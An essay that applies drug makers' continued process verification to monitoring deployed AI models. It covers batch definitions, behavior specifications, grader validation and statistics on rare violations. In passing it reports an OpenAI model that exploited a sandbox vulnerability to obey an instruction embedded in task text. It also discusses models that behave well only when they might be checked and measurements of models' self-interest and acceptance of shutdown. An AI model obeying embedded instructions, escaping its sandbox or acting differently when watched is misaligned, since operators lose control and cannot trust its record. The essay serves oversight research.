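# Verifying that deployed AI models stay aligned: lessons from continued process verification in drug manufacturing

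## What drug makers changed in 2011, and the comparison with AI models

Process validation is how a drug manufacturer shows that its process reliably makes medicine of the right quality. For decades most companies treated it as something to finish before selling the drug. They made a few batches under close observation, tested them heavily and filed the report. In January 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised manufacturers to keep validating for as long as they make the product. It calls the part done during routine production continued process verification. The manufacturer keeps collecting production data, analyzes them statistically and looks for signs that the process has changed.

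Developers of AI models have a comparable problem. A laboratory tests a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, before releasing it, and people outside the laboratory then use it for months. The laboratory wants the model to be aligned, meaning that it follows a written specification of how it should act, including when nobody is testing it. Passing the tests is evidence mainly about how the model behaved at the time. The question is whether the drug makers' method could let a laboratory keep confirming that a released model still behaves as intended.

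### Why testing the finished drug is not enough

US rules require manufacturers to test their drugs, but testing uses up tablets meant for patients, so a manufacturer tests only a small sample. The FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. Suppose one tablet in a thousand is defective, or 2,000 in the batch. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is about 90% (0.999^100). If all 100 tablets in the sample are good, the manufacturer can conclude with 95% confidence only that less than about 3% of the batch, or 60,000 tablets, is defective.

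Samples taken in practice can be less representative than random ones. In early 1972, patients at Devonport Hospital in England received dextrose drips from a batch of 660 bottles, some of which contained bacteria. The government's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (1972), put the deaths at five. *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution* attributed at least four to acute endotoxic shock, a reaction to bacterial toxins. According to the London Review of Books' *Bacillus cereus*, the autoclave (the steam chamber that sterilizes the bottles) had underheated its lower trays, but the testing took place at the top, where the bottles were fine, so testing more bottles from there would not have helped.

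A test can also miss the defect that matters. The FDA's *Guideline on General Principles of Process Validation* (1987), which covered medical devices as well as drugs, gives several examples. One company's heart valves met all specifications for materials and dimensions but fractured in use, because machining had left microscopic scratches on the wire support where metal fatigue began. Another company's insulin syringes looked clean on inspection, but the company recalled them because silicone oil from the manufacturing process was clogging the needles. The FDA held that manufacturers cannot inspect or test quality into a finished product. They have to build it in by controlling each step, with end-product testing as one check among several.

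### Three good batches

In 1987 the FDA defined validation as documented evidence that gives "a high degree of assurance" that a process will consistently make product meeting its specifications. A manufacturer wrote a protocol stating what it would test and what counted as passing. It checked that the equipment worked as installed, then ran the process several times, including under "worst case" conditions at the edges of the permitted range. If the runs passed, the process stayed valid until something changed. A new blender, formulation, package or raw material supplier could require revalidation.

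In the guideline, the FDA set no number of runs but asked for enough to show that the process was reproducible and to measure how much it varied from run to run. The industry settled on three, and the FDA reinforced the habit. Its 1994 guide for inspectors, *Oral Solid Dosage Forms Pre/Post Approval Issues*, states, "At least three batches are needed to demonstrate consistency." The FDA now states in *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* that neither its regulations nor its policy sets a minimum, and concedes that its own past language helped spread the idea of a three-run minimum.

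Three passing batches are weak evidence by themselves. A process that spoils one batch in five will still pass three in a row about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). People in the industry knew this. James Agalloco, a consultant with nearly 40 years in pharmaceuticals, recalled in Pharmaceutical Technology's *Risk-Based Thinking in Process Validation* (2011) that an early draft of the 1987 guideline had called for three runs and that some companies wanted two. An industry committee proposed "a statistically significant number of batches" as a compromise. Companies already running three or more protested, the committee realized that three was nowhere near statistically significant, and its final comments left the number out. Agalloco still defended the custom of three runs. If 30 batches is a rough statistical minimum, a product made once every 18 months would take 45 years to validate.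 Manufacturers also learn a good deal about a process while developing it, which a count of passes doesn't include. And he thought the number of initial runs hardly mattered, because routine production lasts far longer and supplies far more evidence.

On that last point he and the regulators were close.

### The three stages

The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) replaced the agency's 1987 guideline and widened the definition of validation to cover all the evidence that a manufacturer gathers and evaluates about a process, from its initial design through routine commercial production. The document is advisory, but the law requires manufacturers to follow good manufacturing practice, and a drug made in violation of it counts as adulterated even if the drug itself has no defect.

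The FDA divided the work into three stages. In process design (stage 1), the manufacturer works out the commercial process from laboratory and pilot-scale experiments and decides how to control it. In process qualification (stage 2), it shows that the real plant, with its usual staff and materials, can reproducibly make acceptable product. The manufacturer must finish this stage before selling the product, with rare exceptions such as a medically necessary drug in short supply. Continued process verification (stage 3) lasts for the life of the process.

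The aim of stage 3 is to keep the process in a state of control, meaning that its controls consistently give assurance of continued performance and quality. The FDA expected this to take effort because people generally don't know at the design stage the full range of variation in materials and conditions that will occur in a commercial plant, and a running process is likely to encounter previously undetected sources of variation.

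Stage 3 data cover incoming ingredients, half-finished material, the running conditions of the process and the finished product. Trained staff review the trends, and the FDA recommended that a statistician, or someone with adequate training in statistical process control, design the plan for collecting and analyzing the data. Measured values are more useful than pass/fail results, which look the same whether the process is steady or drifting toward the edge of its specification. The FDA had already made this point in 1987.

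The manufacturer keeps sampling as heavily as it did for qualification until it has enough data to estimate how much the process normally varies. Then it sets a routine level, which it reconsiders from time to time. *Process Validation* (McNally, 2010), a set of slides from the FDA's compliance office, calls this a stepped-down approach, particularly for processes that have no comparable predecessor or have just changed significantly.

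Besides statistics, customer complaints, reports of adverse reactions, unusual yields and machine operators' comments count as evidence. The FDA wanted the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects product, to meet production staff periodically and go over what they had seen. If the data give reason to change the process, the manufacturer writes down its reasons and gets the quality unit's approval before making the change. Some changes require the manufacturer to return to the design or qualification stage.

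The agency also asked for procedures that guard against both "overreaction to individual events" and failure to detect unintended variation. Guarding against one error can make the other more likely, and avoiding both depends on an old distinction in quality engineering.

### Common causes and special causes

Common-cause variation is the routine scatter of a stable process, the sum of many small influences not worth tracing individually. Special-cause variation has a specific cause that someone can find. For example, a press might make tablets with a target weight of 500 mg that normally weigh between 494 and 506 mg, because the powder flows a little unevenly, the humidity varies and the scale has its own error. A tablet of 495 mg needs no explanation. But suppose the average drops to 496 mg and stays there, and a mechanic finds a worn feeder. The feeder is a special cause, and replacing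 it brings the average back up.

Suppose the operator treats every light or heavy tablet as a fault and adjusts the dial after each one to cancel its error. If the tablets' random deviations are independent, each new tablet's error is its own deviation minus the previous tablet's. The variances of the two deviations add, so reacting to noise doubles the variance and widens the spread of weights by about 41%. The opposite mistake is to get so used to harmless readings of 495 that nobody notices when the average moves.

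Manufacturers usually tell the two kinds of variation apart with control charts, which are plots with limits computed from the process's own past variation. McNally listed five patterns to look for: a gradual drift, a sudden shift in the average, outliers, a change in the amount of scatter, and recurring cycles. The FDA's 2008 draft used the word "drift", which the agency replaced with "variability" in the final text. McNally pointed out that a manufacturer has to understand the ordinary scatter, and where possible measure it, before it can see a drift. A stable process can still have poor quality, since a press's output can scatter steadily but far too widely.

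### The European version

European regulators ask for much the same thing under the name ongoing process verification. Under the European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice, manufacturers monitor quality throughout a product's life, follow an approved protocol, use statistical tools where appropriate and consider small changes that add up over time. (The annex also describes "continuous process verification", which despite its name is an alternative way of doing the initial validation.) The old custom of using three consecutive batches for initial validation is still generally acceptable, perhaps with further data from later batches.

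That may not last. Medicines inspectorates in many countries align their standards through the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S). Its *Recommendations on Qualification and Validation* (2026), in force since October 1, 2026, describes the three-batch wording as transitory and states that ongoing verification has replaced periodic revalidation. An FDA official co-chaired the working group (PIC/S, 2026), so the American and European approaches seem to be converging.

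A contamination case has also prompted a proposal to make the European rules binding on more companies. In mid-2018 regulators found nitrosamines, a class of impurities that includes probable carcinogens, in the sartan family of blood-pressure drugs. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026), one reason was that makers of the active ingredients did not know their own processes and products well enough. Annex 15 is optional for those companies today, but the agency proposes to make it mandatory, with publication planned for April 2028. The case also shows a limit of trending, which cannot detect an impurity that nobody measures.

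### What can change after a model's release

At an AI laboratory, training and pre-release testing roughly correspond to design and qualification. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The laboratory then tests the model on fixed sets of questions and on simulated jobs in which it can use software tools, and has testers try to provoke forbidden behavior. A grader, either a person or another AI model, labels each response as acceptable or as a particular kind of violation. The misbehavior rate for each kind of violation is the share of responses that a fixed grading procedure marks as that kind, usually given per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one response by the model within a conversation. If the rates look tolerable, the laboratory releases the model, often with a published report on the tests.

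After that, a model's behavior can change even if its weights stay the same. The weights are a file and do not wear out as a feeder does, but other parts of the system change. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the laboratory or a business customer writes for the model. Adding one sentence to it, such as a request to be warmer, affects every later conversation under that prompt, and a warmer model may also flatter people or leave out a warning. The model's tools can change too. Once it can send email, a lapse of judgment that would previously have produced only a bad paragraph can lead it to send a message it shouldn't. Engineers also revise the serving software, the programs that run the model on computer chips, for instance to save money by doing the arithmetic at lower precision, and this can alter responses. Users change as well, as new customers sign up or a trick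 for getting round the model's refusals spreads on a forum.

Drug makers also work with a fixed recipe under changing conditions. The FDA asked them to keep the process in control "even as materials, equipment, production environment, personnel, and manufacturing procedures change".

In some respects, an AI laboratory is better placed than a drug plant to carry out continued verification. Agalloco wrote in Pharmaceutical Technology that in 20 years at three large companies, he came across only six products that needed more than 30 batches in a year. A popular chatbot produces millions of responses a day, and grading a response does not destroy it. A laboratory also does not need a perfect history to begin. For drugs already on the market, the FDA suggested starting with stage 3, continued process verification.

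AI developers understand their models less well than drug makers understand their processes. The FDA warned that qualification may not give adequate assurance if the manufacturer does not also understand the process and its variations. A chemist can often trace an impurity to a solvent or a reaction step, but researchers can seldom trace a bad answer to its cause in the model's weights.

### Two reasons for doubt

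A drug maker tests incoming powder and rejects bad shipments, so its process gets roughly the same inputs each week. An AI laboratory can block some requests but has to accept most of what people type. If the misbehavior rate rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000 turns in September, the model may have changed, or students back from vacation may be asking different questions, and the laboratory cannot tell which from the rate alone. Statistical control requires a stable process for comparison, and it is unclear whether production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles, is ever stable enough.

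The other doubt concerns rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million turns and handles 100 million turns a day, of which the laboratory grades a random 10,000. Harm then occurs about 100 times a day, but the graders see a case only about once in 100 days. This is the same problem as with the 100 tablets, except that one very bad response, such as an agent deleting a company's database, may matter more than thousands of mildly bad ones. Drug makers have long faced a similar problem with sterility. The US pharmacopeia, which the FDA quoted in 1987, stated that no sampling plan can show with complete assurance that the untested units are sterile. Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on controlling the sterilizer's time and temperature, which they can measure on every run. It is an open question whether AI laboratories have a comparable condition that they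 could measure and control to prevent rare misbehavior.

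## Deciding what counts as the process, the batch and the specification

In drug manufacturing, the process is the sequence of steps in the plant, a batch is what one run of those steps yields, and the specification is a list of tests with limits. None of these has an obvious counterpart at an AI laboratory, so the laboratory must choose its own definitions, and its choices determine which problems it can detect.

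### Training or serving

Two parts of a laboratory's work could count as the process. The training pipeline turns data, code and computing power into models. The serving system turns requests into responses. It consists of the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools, any filters that screen requests or responses, and the software that runs them.

If the process is the training pipeline, each model is one unit of output, and monitoring means comparing one release with the next, which might reveal that newer models flatter people more than older ones did. But the data arrive slowly. At a 2015 forum on biological drugs that BioProcess International covered, a speaker from the manufacturer Baxalta described collecting data from about 30 batches before setting statistical alert limits. A laboratory that released a model every two months would need five years to reach 30. By then its engineers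 would have rewritten much of the pipeline, so the 30 models would hardly come from one process.

If the process is the serving system, each response is a unit and data are plentiful. The laboratory can detect when a new system prompt doubles the rate of some violation, but it will miss a flaw introduced in training because that flaw is part of the baseline. If a model flatters users as much six months after release as it did on the first day, the chart stays flat.

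For continued process verification, it seems better to treat the serving system as the process, because it runs every day. A new set of weights then counts as a change large enough to need its own qualification, and users' requests count as the incoming materials.

This choice requires the laboratory to keep the serving system unchanged long enough to verify it. An FDA speaker at the 2015 forum described an applicant that adjusted several steps of its process almost daily and defended the changes as in the spirit of continued verification. The agency did not accept the argument. A laboratory that edits its system prompt every day would be in much the same position.

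### A release, a week or a conversation

US drug rules, in eCFR's *§ 210.3 Definitions*, define a batch as a quantity of material "intended to have uniform character and quality, within specified limits" and made under a single order in one cycle. The medical device rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 820.3 Definitions*, also allows a batch to consist of devices with the same software version. By analogy, a model release could count as a batch, and one misbehavior rate per release is enough to compare versions. But every copy of the weights is identical, so a release has none of the unit-to-unit variation that manufacturers sample a batch to find. The variation arises in use, and a single rate per release cannot show that a model's third month was worse than its first.

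Continuous manufacturing is a closer match. Some plants feed in powder at one end and take out tablets at the other without stopping, so they must decide where one batch ends and the next begins. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023), a company can define a batch by the quantity of output, the quantity of input or the running time at a fixed flow rate. An AI laboratory could likewise define a batch as a million turns or a day's traffic.

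The length of a batch affects whether a brief fault shows up. Suppose a violation normally occurs 20 times per 100,000 turns, and a faulty update raises this to 200 for three hours before engineers reverse it. With steady traffic, the rate is about 43 for the day but only about 23 for the week, which looks like noise. Overall rates can also hide a fault that affects only one business customer. If that customer accounts for 1% of traffic and its rate jumps from 20 to 500, the overall rate rises only to about 25.

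Because a batch should have uniform character, it also should not mix turns from before and after a change. If the laboratory replaces the system prompt on Wednesday afternoon, it should end the batch then and start another. Drug makers give each lot a number from which they can determine its complete history, from manufacture to distribution. A laboratory can do the equivalent by storing with every turn the versions of the weights, system prompt, tools and serving software that produced it. Otherwise it may know that Thursday's results were bad but not which turns came from the new software.

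The smallest candidate for a batch is a single conversation. Checking whole conversations can reveal a model that follows its rules for 50 turns and breaks them on the 60th, which a daily rate would hide. But at 20 violations per 100,000 turns, a ten-turn conversation has a 99.8% chance of containing none, so almost every point on a chart would be zero. It makes more sense to treat conversations as clusters within a batch. Twenty violations give the same rate per turn whether they occur in 20 conversations or in one, but those in one conversation probably share a single cause and are weaker evidence of how the model behaves in general.

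Makers of biological drugs often work in campaigns, which are runs of batches that share raw materials or equipment. Differences between campaigns can set off alarms on an ordinary control chart even when they are part of the process's normal long-term variation. A panel at the 2015 forum discussed monitoring campaigns separately from the batches within them. An AI laboratory could use the same two levels, treating a model release as a campaign and a day's traffic under one configuration as a batch.

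### How drug makers choose what to measure

In its guidance on pharmaceutical development, the FDA advises companies to begin with a profile of the product that the patient needs, covering its intended use, how the patient takes it, the dose, and requirements such as purity and sterility. From the profile and earlier experience, the company derives the critical quality attributes, which are properties that should stay within an appropriate limit, range or distribution to ensure the desired quality. For a tablet, these typically concern purity, strength, stability and how the drug is released. For an inhaled drug, they also include aerodynamic properties. The company revises the list as experiments show how much variation in each property matters.

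Risk to the patient determines the ranking. ICH (2023), a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company can lower the risk by making harm less likely, but in its notes on applying the guidelines, ICH bases an attribute's criticality mainly on severity, so criticality stays the same however well the company manages the risk. Process Development Forum's *Quality risk management* ranks sterility and impurities as high, appearance and friability (how easily a tablet crumbles) as medium, and scratches on the container as low. An attribute whose failure would have severe consequences stays in the high group even if it seldom fails, and the company has to keep monitoring it. By that logic, a laboratory should keep checking whether its model helps people make weapons even if the last four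 models refused.

The ranking depends on knowing how an attribute affects a patient. At the 2015 forum, Timothy Schofield of the drug maker MedImmune described a chain in which the process determines the quality attributes, the attributes determine what the drug does in the body, and that determines safety and efficacy. Drug companies study the middle link in clinical trials. For a model, the chain runs from the serving system to the response, then to what a person or another program does with it, and then to any harm. AI laboratories have much less evidence on the middle link. They can count flattering replies more easily than the bad decisions people made because of those replies, so for now their severity ratings are largely judgment.

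### Two clauses of a behavior specification

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the two companies want their models to behave, and are the nearest things to a product specification. They are not yet acceptance criteria, which under US drug regulations include the specifications, the quality levels for accepting or rejecting a batch, and a sampling plan (eCFR). A clause that describes what a model should do supplies only the specification.

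One clause of the Model Spec gives instructions from the people directing a task priority over instructions embedded in the task's material, according to *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*, a post by Foretellix, a company that verifies self-driving software. In one incident, an OpenAI model was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service. The task text included an instruction to post them to GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model did so after finding a vulnerability in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Judging from public information, Foretellix thinks OpenAI had marked this kind of conflict for testing but never tested it.

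Another common clause ranks the operator (the business that deploys the model) above the user, as long as the operator's instructions do not contradict the developer's rules. Both clauses can become attributes that a grader could measure. The rates below are illustrative.

| | Obeying embedded instructions | Breaking an operator's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant turns | The model has read an instruction in a file, web page or tool result that conflicts with its operator's or user's instructions | The user asks for something that the operator has validly excluded |
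| Violation | The model takes any step toward carrying out the embedded instruction | The model supplies what the operator excluded |
| Severity | High: it may send out data or alter files | Low: for example, a bank's assistant writes a poem |
| Tolerable rate | 10 per 100,000 relevant turns | 200 per 100,000 relevant turns |

The laboratory sets the tolerable rates by working backward from harm. Suppose the model handles 100 million turns a day, and 10,000 of them contain a conflicting embedded instruction. If the laboratory tolerates one violation a day, the limit is 1 in 10,000 relevant turns. Showing with 95% confidence that the model meets this limit takes about 30,000 relevant turns without a violation, which is every such turn for three days. For the operator's restrictions, if 5 million turns a day are relevant and the laboratory tolerates 10,000 stray answers a day, the limit is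 200 per 100,000 relevant turns.

Each rate should count only relevant turns. If the laboratory divided by all turns, the rate of obeying embedded instructions would fall whenever people uploaded fewer files, even if the model had not improved. A clause may also need more than one attribute. Some operators' restrictions protect other customers' data, and leaking that data is far worse than writing a poem the operator had ruled out. If one rate covered both, a few leaks could go unnoticed among thousands of poems, so leaks need a separate rate with a much lower limit.

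If a laboratory set the limit only by measuring what the model already does and adding a margin, it would turn the model's existing faults into its standard. Drug makers do rely partly on past performance. For half-finished material, US rules require them to base specifications on the past average and variation where possible, while keeping them consistent with the specifications for the finished drug. But EFPIA (2023), the European drug industry's trade association, complained that limits were coming primarily from statistical assessment and called for specifications centered on the patient.

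Some clauses are hard to reduce to a single measurable attribute. In his part of *Human-AI Alignment*, a tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai raised the problem of objectively grading "appropriate indications of uncertainty". Most tests mark "I don't know" as wrong, which rewards guessing. A laboratory that counted only wrong answers could instead reward a model for never giving a definite answer. It would probably need to track both wrong answers and non-answers, with a limit on each.

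### Evaluating the process that aligns models

These attributes all concern the outputs of one model. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposed testing the code that produces an aligned model instead. Researchers would build many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a small program that checks whether the outcome is a failure, such as unfair treatment, an AI taking control or everyone dying. They would run the training code inside each environment, get a different model each time and then run the simulation. If the code did not fail across a large random sample of environments, it would be unlikely to fail in another one from the same distribution.

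If the code fails in a fraction ε of environments, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − ε)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%, researchers need 299 passes and no failures, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000. Each trial is a training run on data that somebody has to synthesize, and Kalai acknowledged that the method would have to become more efficient to be practical.

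He also raised a larger difficulty, which is that the guarantee applies to the designers' distribution of environments rather than to the real world. The designers can only try to choose a distribution that could plausibly have produced the real world. A broad range of simulations is still safer than one detailed simulation that might be wrong, but running more of them will not help if they all omit the same feature of reality.

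Small versions could still be worthwhile. FDA representatives at the 2015 forum called the old three-batch requirement a "negative experiment", in which a failure is very informative. If training code produced a power-seeking model in two of five toy environments, it would have a serious problem regardless of the results in the other three.

Unlike output monitoring, Kalai's method lets researchers observe long-term consequences that nobody could safely allow in reality. It might also help with harms that graders cannot recognize. His tutorial slides give the example of a security vulnerability hidden in safe-looking code, which may be undetectable even with superintelligent oversight. Drug makers face a milder version of this problem with viruses and sterility, where the FDA considers it essential to control the process itself.

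On the other hand, simulated training runs cannot reveal later changes to a deployed model's system prompt. Their results also apply only to a particular version of the training code, which laboratories keep revising. Monitoring uses real traffic, so it doesn't require guessing which worlds are plausible. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it, and observes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Drug validation also mixes them. Kalai's proposal, which had no paper when he presented it, seems most useful as extra evidence at the design stage, and it gives no reason to monitor less after release.

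### Stable behavior and good dispositions

McNally, in *State of Control Over the Lifecycle and Process Validation*, gave an example of a stable process with unacceptable output. Its control chart had an average of about 101 and control limits of roughly 89 and 113, but the specification allowed only 95 to 105. If the values followed a bell curve, about 22% of them would fall outside the specification. A model that gives dangerous medical advice at the same rate every week is likewise stable but unacceptable. Detecting this problem requires comparing the rate with a specification limit as well as the control limits. Capability indices measure the margin between the process's variation and its specification limits.

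A harder objection is that even an acceptable rate doesn't show why a model behaves well. Two models could refuse to help with fraud equally often, one because it has a settled aversion to fraud and the other because it has learned to refuse when somebody might be checking. Their charts would look the same. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) draws a related distinction, for models that make decisions for organizations, between following the organization's decision policy and merely reaching the same conclusions. A model that merely reaches the same conclusions could agree with the policy on every past case and depart from it on an unusual one. *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment* recommends tracking how often models misbehave, but concedes that a good score is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding dangerous misalignment.

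Good behavior is evidence of a good disposition to the extent that a bad one would have led to violations in the sampled turns. Suppose a careless model misbehaves once in 10,000 turns on average. Its chance of getting through 100,000 random turns without a violation is about 1 in 22,000, so a clean record nearly rules it out. Now suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees an opportunity that arises once in a billion turns. Its chance of a clean record is 99.99%, almost the same as a trustworthy model's, so the record barely helps to tell them apart. The objection therefore holds for models that wait for rare opportunities, but it is too strong as a general claim.

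Sampling more turns of the same kind would help little with the rare case, and sampling different situations would help more. Foretellix recommends a coverage map, in which the laboratory lists combinations of configuration, specification clause and situation, and records which the model has passed and which are untested. The untested combinations count as remaining risk. Production traffic also has an advantage over staged tests because real requests give a model fewer cues that it is being tested.

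Drug makers are also limited in what they can infer from tests. McNally quoted the US pharmacopeia's position that a claim that a product meets its standards applies only to the units tested. Extending the result to the rest of a batch requires a representative sample and an understanding of the process. AI laboratories should keep their claims narrow because, although they can draw a representative sample, they mostly lack that understanding.

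A defensible claim might read: "In September, under configuration 14, graders examined 300,000 random turns and found 30 violations of this kind. That is 10 per 100,000 (95% interval about 7 to 14), against a limit of 20. We found no unexplained change since August." The interval assumes that the graders were right and that the violations did not cluster in a few conversations. The claim describes aligned behavior for one kind of violation in the situations that arose in September. If the laboratory lets the model send email from October 1, it will need new evidence for the turns in which the model sends email.

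## Checking the graders before trusting their readings

The interval in the September claim assumed that the graders labeled every response correctly. Drug makers don't assume that their tests are accurate. If the measured strength of a tablet drops, either the tablets or the instrument may have changed, and a control chart of the readings cannot show which. Under eCFR's *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution*, a US manufacturer must establish and document the accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and reproducibility of its test methods. The FDA also recommended in 2011 that the written plan for process qualification state the validation status of these methods.

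### How a laboratory validates a test

An assay is a test of how much of a substance a sample contains. Under the *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023), the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international guideline, a company writes down in advance what the assay is for and how well it must perform, then runs experiments to test it. In a spiking study, chemists add a known amount of the substance to a mixture of all the other ingredients and check how much of it the assay measures. They add likely impurities to confirm that these don't affect the result. They repeat the measurement at least six times under the same conditions, and then on different days, with different analysts and equipment. Detecting an impurity takes a signal about three times the background noise, and measuring its amount takes about ten times.

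A gauge study estimates how much of the observed variation comes from the instrument. In the version in JMP's *About the Gauge R&R Method* (2026), from a maker of statistics software, several operators each measure a random selection of parts several times. Differences between parts belong to the process. Differences between operators measure reproducibility, and differences between one operator's repeated readings of the same part measure repeatability. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

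observed variance = process variance + measurement variance

An example in JMP's *Measurement Systems Analysis* has a process variance of 1 and a repeatability variance of 0.22, so the process accounts for 82% of the variance the company observes (1/1.22). The specification is 10 units wide, and six standard deviations of measurement error take up 28% of that width. Measurement error could therefore decide whether a part close to the limit passes or fails. *Gauge R & R studies*, from the US standards institute NIST, outlines a study that also covers bias and drift, which matter when a company uses the same instrument for years.

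### The same study on an AI grader

Researchers have begun to borrow these methods. Two papers on the reliability of AI judges and observers, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) and *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), cite the car industry's manual on measurement systems. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a benchmark from analytical chemistry, under which the standard deviation of repeated scores should be less than 10% of their average.

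Repeatability is the easiest property to check, because a laboratory only has to grade the same responses again. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of models for German public administration, researchers had GPT-4o mini grade 200 responses per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to separate good models from bad ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbors in the ranking. Setting the grader's temperature (which controls randomness) to zero doesn't guarantee identical output. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) still found variation between identical runs of two small models, though much of it may have been harmless rewording.

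A grader can also be perfectly repeatable and wrong every time. For pass/fail labels, sensitivity is the share of real violations the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses it passes. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The laboratory estimates sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader's labels with those of careful human reviewers.

A grader has to be compared with human reviewers on the kind of material it will grade in practice, just as chemists test an assay with the tablet's other ingredients present. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, but its score on a single solution was typically off by about 11 points. Measured against one expert's grades, it was good enough to replace a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but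 not on those written by language models. A laboratory that validated its grader only on human writing could therefore badly overestimate its accuracy on model output.

### When almost every flag is false

Specificity matters most when violations are rare. Suppose there are 4 violations per 100,000 turns, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Many graders in use are much worse. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87% and a false-positive rate of about 3% when judging whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The table shows what the hypothetical grader would flag in 100,000 turns at the original violation rate and at double that rate.

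| Per 100,000 turns | True rate of 4 | True rate of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations flagged | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Total flags | 103.6 | 107.2 |
| Share of flags that are real | 3.5% | 6.7% |

Doubling the misbehavior raises total flags by only 3.5%. Nobody would notice the increase, because chance alone moves a count of about 104 by 10 or so in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling from total flags at the usual 5% significance level, the laboratory would need nearly 13 million graded turns before the change and as many after it. With a perfect grader, it would need about 590,000 in each period.

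Grading more turns also doesn't correct for changes in the grader. If its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.104%, the number of flagged turns would increase about as much as if the model's misbehavior had doubled.

### Correcting the count

If the laboratory knows the grader's error rates, it can work backward from the flags to the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

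true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (103.6 − 100) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 4 per 100,000. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply the formula to AI graders. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. They simulated a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded responses and 200 human-labeled ones. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals did about 95% of the time.

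The correction works well when what it measures is common, but it fails for rare violations because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, one of which is uncertain. Suppose people label 10,000 acceptable responses to estimate the false-positive rate. They should find about 10 false alarms, but could easily find 8 or 12. With 8, the corrected rate is 26 per 100,000, and with 12 it is minus 18. Estimating the false-positive rate to within 2 per 100,000 would take about 10 million human labels. This problem arose when *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a movie dataset. The specificity estimate was based on only three labels, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

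Having people check every flag is more practical. At five minutes each, 104 flags take almost nine hours, and the reviewers confirm one real violation for every 29 flags. The false alarms then drop out of the count, so the laboratory could detect a doubling with about 650,000 turns in each period instead of 13 million. That means reviewing about 700 flags per period, which would take one person about a week and a half. A second AI grader could reduce the work further, particularly if it works differently from the first and so makes different mistakes. The reviewers must also be accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add one spurious violation for every 3.6 real ones.

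A laboratory can't find the violations a grader missed by checking only the turns it flagged. In the example, only about one in 250,000 unflagged turns is a real violation, so reading a sample of them is impractical. The laboratory can instead do its own spiking study by mixing known violations into the stream and counting how many the grader flags. If the grader flags 180 out of 200, its sensitivity is probably between 85% and 93%. This estimate depends on how realistic the planted violations are, and it will be too high if they are easier to spot than real ones.

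### An instrument with a stated precision

Reports of drift in a model's behavior often give one rate before a change and another after it, without estimating how much two readings of an unchanged model would differ. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure that difference. The experiments used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or autonomy that its task does not require) and 30 on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. Kaplan also used 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. A larger Llama model labeled the replies, and when it graded 600 of them again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

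In the null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength, much as chemists spike a sample with a known amount of a substance. Kaplan trained each version further on 6,000 medical questions, with 0% to 100% of the answers subtly harmful, and compared it with the version trained only on correct answers. This separates the effect of the harmful content from that of the extra training. With reasoning on, training on only harmful answers cut the share of Qwen's answers on self-interest that were aligned from 96.6% to 84.5%, a drop of 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17). The share of the harmful requests it refused fell from 79% to 62%.

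The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in these comparisons. Most of the rest came from the models' randomness, and Kaplan concluded that asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better grader. I would not apply this conclusion to rare violations in production traffic, because 97% of the flags in the example above are the grader's mistakes. The noise figure also leaves out mistakes that the grader makes consistently, because grading the same replies twice measures only how repeatable the grades are.

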